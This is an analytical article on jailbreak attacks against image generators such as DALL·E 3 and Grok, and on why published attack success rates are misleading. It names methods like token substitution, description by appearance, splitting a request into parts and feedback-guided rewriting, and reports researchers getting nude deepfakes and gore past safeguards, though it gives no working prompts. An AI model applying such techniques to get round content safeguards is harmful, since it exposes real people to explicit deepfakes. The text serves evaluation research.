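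According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, Mindgard's researchers could also still make nude deepfakes of real people, even though OpenAI had said it had solved this problem.

OpenAI replied that it had investigated and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", and that it uses several layers of protection. But B2B News (2026) reports that Mindgard said small further changes could still produce troubling pictures. The BBC saw how the researchers had made the images and withheld the wording.

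These accounts give no success rate, so they don't contradict OpenAI's figures. A system that stops 99% of test prompts can still fail repeatedly on one type of prompt, especially if nobody thought to include that type in the test. The fix and the new variations also resemble what happened with blocklists.

The weakness extended beyond OpenAI. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had also got sexual and violent images from Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, with a simple prompt that never explicitly requested them. SpaceXAI warns in its terms of service that suggestive or coarse language may lead to sexual or violent responses, but Mindgard found that Grok could produce nudity and gore with little or no instruction.

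## What reported success rates measure

Three teams have measured how well SneakyPrompt, which searches for substitute tokens, works on DALL·E 3. In the study of metaphorical prompts, it produced an unsafe picture for 40% or 55% of the starting prompts, depending on the judge. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports nudity in 4.67% of the resulting pictures. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reports no successes.

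These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The teams used different prompts and judges, DALL·E 3 may have changed between the tests, and a share of prompts is a different measure from a share of pictures.

### Passing the filters without breaking a rule

An attack's bypass rate can be far higher than its success rate. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reported both for five attacks on seven open generators, starting from 400 prompts that covered eight kinds of harm. GPT-4o-mini checked each reworded prompt, and a trained classifier checked the picture. GPT-4o then judged the pictures that got through, and people reviewed its decisions. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as shares of all prompts.

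| Attack | Passed both filters | Harmful according to GPT-4o | Harmful according to GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Description by appearance | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| DACA (division into parts) | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% |

Describing a subject by its appearance got past the filters seven times as often as SneakyPrompt but succeeded less often. It got past the filters about half the time on all seven generators, and its success rate never exceeded 6%.

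Human reviewers could lower the success rate but not raise it, because the last column counts a picture only if GPT-4o had already flagged it as harmful. The supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* gives the formula. The small gap between the last two columns therefore shows that GPT-4o was usually right when it flagged a picture, but it doesn't show how many harmful pictures GPT-4o missed. In a separate test on about 11,400 AI-generated pictures, GPT-4o flagged 86% of the unsafe ones.

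The benchmark's definition of a jailbreak also requires the picture to match the original request, but its success formula omits this condition. A harmful picture therefore counts as a success even if it is unrelated to that request.

### Prompts, pictures and tries

Some papers count a prompt as successful if any of several pictures breaks the rules. Mustafa and colleagues call this measure ASR-N, where N is the number of pictures. If each picture has an independent 10% chance of breaking the rules, ASR-1 is 10%, ASR-4 is 34%, ASR-8 (the number of tries in *JANUS*, 2026) is 57% and ASR-30 is 96%, although the attack and the service are the same.

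The highest published success rate against DALL·E 3 in the RISE paper's survey is 85.71%, from *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In their attack, FGPI, a model looks at each picture and then rewrites the prompt. They made 20 attempts in each of seven categories of harm, with up to three rounds of rewriting, and 120 of the 140 attempts succeeded. But 79 of those succeeded before any rewriting, so much of the success rate doesn't come from the feedback.

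Cao and colleagues count pictures instead. Their attack, RPG-RT, trains a language model on the service's responses. On DALL·E 3, it succeeded with 94 of 300 pictures (31.33%), 30 from each of ten starting prompts. Pictures from the same starting prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Three prompts that always worked and seven that hardly ever did would give about the same rate.

| Attack and published rate on DALL·E 3 | What the rate counts | Subject | Judge |
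|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI, 85.71% | Attempts with up to three rounds of rewriting | Seven kinds of harm | Any of five detectors |
| RPG-RT, 31.33% | Single pictures | Nudity | NudeNet, a nudity detector |
| RISE, 13.33% | Prompts with three pictures each | Nudity | People |

The subject of a prompt can affect the success rate as much as the attack does. Zhang and colleagues ran the prompts of *T2I-RiskyPrompt* through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an image filter and no attack. Risky pictures got through for 14% of the prompts for explicit pornography and 94% of those for political metaphors. When Q16 replaced that filter, the rates were 72% for explicit pornography and 56% for political metaphors. Readers can therefore infer little about nudity from the 86% success rate that Choi and colleagues reported for political pictures in ChatGPT.

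Even the starting prompts are open to dispute. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel the I2P prompts, 36% were labeled safe or irrelevant and 35% were labeled as copyright, a category missing from the original labels. Jin and colleagues consider this an error, which isn't quite right because I2P's prompts were chosen by their pictures, not their wording. But a paper that treats every I2P prompt as a request for something forbidden makes an assumption that many of the prompts don't support.

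### How a 1% rate becomes 5.9%

Suppose a researcher attacks the cat-free service and gets 1,000 pictures, of which 10 show a cat. An automatic judge finds 95% of the cats and wrongly flags 5% of the other pictures. The number it reports is

$$0.95\times10+0.05\times990=9.5+49.5=59$$

so a true rate of 1% looks like 5.9%, and only about one flag in six is right. If the service had drawn no cats at all, the judge would still have reported 50.

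The same judge's errors distort the count only slightly when violations are common. If 400 of the 1,000 pictures showed cats, it would count 410. A judge can therefore be accurate enough for measuring success rates on an open generator with weak safeguards but give badly misleading results on a commercial service.

Better judges have this problem too. In the *JailbreakDiffBench* test, where nearly half the pictures were unsafe, GPT-4o classified 92% of all the pictures correctly and wrongly flagged only 2.9% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of the pictures had been unsafe, it would have flagged 3.7% of them all as unsafe, and more than three quarters of those flags would have been wrong.

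An attack that learns from the judge can make this worse. In the cat example, five of every six pictures the judge marks as successes contain no cat, so the attack learns to produce pictures that the judge misclassifies, which researchers call reward hacking.

### The judges in the RISE audit

Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle, an AI security company, published RISE in September 2026. They labelled about 1,300 generated pictures from several services as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations. They then tested the automatic judges that earlier papers had used, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, which they gave written criteria for each category.

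The table shows the results for nudity. "Found" is the share of real violations that a judge flagged, and "right" is the share of its flags that were real violations.

| Service | Violations in the sample | NudeNet found / right | InternVL2 found / right | Gemini found / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 (28%) | 8% / 67% | 79% / 35% | 70% / 67% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 (33%) | 24% / 71% | 95% / 33% | 71% / 68% |
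| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 (25%) | 5% / 17% | 95% / 29% | 91% / 56% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 (16%) | 12% / 60% | 88% / 19% | 73% / 51% |
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 (53%) | 55% / 88% | 83% / 70% | 76% / 87% |

On the first four services, NudeNet found only 5% to 24% of the violations. InternVL2, a general model that interprets pictures, found most of them, but only 19% to 35% of its flags were right. Those percentages are barely higher than the share of violations in each sample, so if it had flagged every picture, its flags would have been right almost as often. Both did much better on Leonardo.ai, where violations were more common and probably more obvious.

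FGPI's set of five detectors did no better on other subjects. On 433 DALL·E 3 pictures involving hate, self-injury, suicide and violence, 24% of the pictures it flagged were violations, compared with 20% of all the pictures. It found 66% of the violations, which implies that it also flagged roughly half of the other pictures. FGPI's 56% success rate before any rewriting could therefore consist largely of false alarms. But many of the 433 pictures were near misses from White Circle's own attack, which are harder to judge than ordinary pictures, and FGPI's developers may have wanted to count borderline pictures.

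Some papers check their results with a second detector. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports success rates of 100% with NudeNet and 84% with a detector from Falconsai for the same attack on the same filter. The paper presents these rates as a sign that its results are sound. Two people also checked 100 samples, which is better evidence because two detectors can make the same mistakes. Automated checks can also disagree, as in one of the RISE tests, where an attack scored 100% with the Falconsai detector and 0% with Gemini.

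Gemini was the best of these judges, but the comparison favours it. Kharlapenko and colleagues revised its instructions after looking at its mistakes in trial runs, and chose its threshold using human labels. They also selected the main nudity pictures by Gemini's own score, leaving out those between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.7, where a small error in the score would be most likely to change the classification.

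The threshold has a large effect. In a set of 582 labelled pictures, 37% were violations. The published results imply that Gemini flagged about 45% of the pictures at a threshold of 0.7 and about 15% at 0.8. Some other models were hardly usable as judges. GPT-4.1, for instance, refused to judge 242 of the pictures.

### How far people agree

The human labels are also uncertain. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

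$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. In *DiSCO* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 87.3% of pictures and kappa was 0.741, so they would have agreed on about 51% by chance.

Agreement among the White Circle annotators was only 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, and 0.24 to 0.38 for the other four subjects. They had little guidance and three labels to choose from, whereas *DiSCO* calculated its figure after dropping the 52 pictures that at least one annotator had marked as uncertain, so part of the difference comes from leaving out the hard cases. Because agreement was low, some of the judges' apparent errors on these subjects may be on pictures that people also disagree about.

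An attack's success is easier to judge when the rules are clear. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) studied attacks that make a generator write forbidden text inside a picture. A judge can compare that text with the request, and GPT-4o agreed with people 92.5% of the time (kappa 0.85). Deciding whether a red liquid is blood is harder. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three image classifiers with human labels on 400 pictures before choosing one. The classifiers agreed with the labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time, so a team that skipped this comparison could easily have picked a bad judge.

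### Old attacks on DALL·E 3

Kharlapenko and colleagues also reran earlier attacks. On open models, SneakyPrompt matched its published success rate of 100%. Description by appearance reached 96%, down from a published 100%, and MacPrompt reached 92%, down from 96%. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0% when people reviewed the pictures.

All three attacks also scored 0% on DALL·E 3 under the original judges, so bad judges can't explain the drop. OpenAI may have strengthened the service since the attacks were published. Some of the earlier figures were bypass rates or covered subjects other than nudity.

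The copies of the attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. GPT-4 now refuses to do the rewriting needed for description by appearance, so the team used another model. They also used another model for MacPrompt, which they rebuilt from its published description. The copies' good results on open models are only weak evidence that they matched the originals, because the earlier SDXL results showed that almost any attack can do well on open models.

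In the team's own test system, a stricter filter could reduce an attack's success rate to zero. The system combined an open generator, FLUX.2, with OpenAI's moderation tool, and the team changed only the score at which the tool blocked sexual content. One attack trained with Gemini as its judge succeeded for 13.0% of pictures at the loose threshold of 0.85 and for none at the strict threshold of 0.05. Training directly against the strict setting didn't help, because there were too few successes to learn from. When the team collected training data for its copy of FGPI, 1,444 requests at the loose setting produced 51 pictures that Gemini classified as violations, while 1,550 requests at the strict setting produced three.

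*GhostPrompt* (2025) reports that 99.0% of its prompts got past ShieldLM-7B, a text filter, and that its method could also produce sexual pictures with DALL·E 3. The method scored 0% on DALL·E 3 in the RISE test, but Kharlapenko and colleagues hadn't reproduced its full search, so this result is weaker than the other three.

### RPG-RT and FGPI again

RPG-RT's code was public, so Kharlapenko and colleagues could run the original program. They didn't have its ten test prompts, so they used 33 others from the material its developers had released. With NudeNet as the judge, the attack succeeded on DALL·E 3 for 17 of the 33 prompts (52%). With Gemini as the judge, 990 requests produced three pictures classified as violating (0.3%).

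The gap between those two percentages looks larger than it is, because one is a share of prompts and the other is a share of pictures. The three pictures came from at most three prompts, so the rate per prompt fell from 52% to 9% or less. People didn't make this count either, and Gemini misses about 30% of violations on DALL·E 3.

A judge that finds only 8% of violations ought to make an attack look worse, not better. The number of tries probably explains much of the puzzle. In the DALL·E 3 sample, NudeNet's figures imply that it wrongly flagged 2 of the 136 pictures that weren't violations, or about 1.5%. If a prompt counts as a success when any of its 30 pictures triggers NudeNet, the chance of at least one false alarm is

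$$1-(1-0.015)^{30}\approx0.36$$

which would give about 12 false successes among 33 prompts. A false alarm rate of 2.4% would give all 17. Reward hacking could easily raise the rate that much, since the attack trains on NudeNet's verdicts.

False alarms at that level can't account for the original 31.33%. Cao and colleagues counted pictures, so NudeNet would have had to be wrong about nearly a third of them. DALL·E 3 may have been easier to attack at the time, or the ten unpublished prompts may have been better than the 33 substitutes. The second explanation is plausible because the successful prompts in the re-test mostly recombined pieces of the human-written ones, and simpler starting prompts gave no successes.

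Kharlapenko and colleagues also trained RPG-RT with Gemini's verdicts instead of NudeNet's, which raised its success rate on DALL·E 3 from 0.3% to 1.7% of pictures. A bad judge can therefore lead researchers to miss a real weakness as well as to report one that doesn't exist.

The team reports finding no usable code or data for FGPI, although Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that both are available online. The team wrote its own version and ran it on the FLUX.2 test system at the loose setting. The original style of judge counted 55 of 75 prompts as successes, while Gemini counted 5. This supports the suspicion about FGPI's judges but doesn't directly test the 85.71% reported on DALL·E 3.

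### The search that did work

A service can score low and still be unsafe. Kharlapenko and colleagues built their own automated attack, also called RISE, which searches over general strategies instead of rewording one prompt at a time. For each service, they used 2,500 requests to find strategies and 1,500 to apply the best five. The table gives the second-stage results for nudity, with three tries per prompt.

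| Service | Success rate according to Gemini | Success rate after human review |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% |

Even with carefully written criteria, Gemini's rates were about 1.5 to almost 2 times the rates after human review. The human reviewers seem to have checked mainly the pictures Gemini had flagged. If so, the right-hand column leaves out any violations Gemini missed.

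These rates are percentages of prompts, and the percentage of pictures that were violations can be lower. If 13.33% of prompts produced at least one violation in three tries, between 4.4% and 13.33% of the pictures were violations, which is still at least 14 times the 0.3% for RPG-RT.

Success rates were very different for other subjects, and a single safety score for each service would hide those differences. After the team corrected for Gemini's errors, the attack succeeded for 0.9% of self-injury prompts on DALL·E 3 and 47.0% on Nano Banana 2. For hateful pictures, DALL·E 3 had the higher rate, at 32.9% compared with 21.3% on Nano Banana 2.

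White Circle has an interest in the outcome, since the audit makes rival attacks look weak and its own look strong. Its staff also labelled the pictures. Counting only explicit violations lowers the success rate of every attack, and a company's rules may also forbid pictures that these annotators called borderline. The teams whose attacks it tested, OpenAI and Google do not seem to have published replies yet.

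*JailbreakDiffBench* offers some independent support, because Jin and colleagues had no attack of their own to promote. They also found much lower success rates than the original papers reported, but they tested open generators behind a strict prompt filter, and SneakyPrompt still succeeded 6% to 8% of the time. Their results therefore support the general warning about published rates more than they support the success rates of zero on DALL·E 3.

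Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release their code and the judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They are withholding the strategies, the final prompts and the unsafe pictures to prevent misuse. Other researchers will be able to run the method but not check the labels behind the 13.33%.
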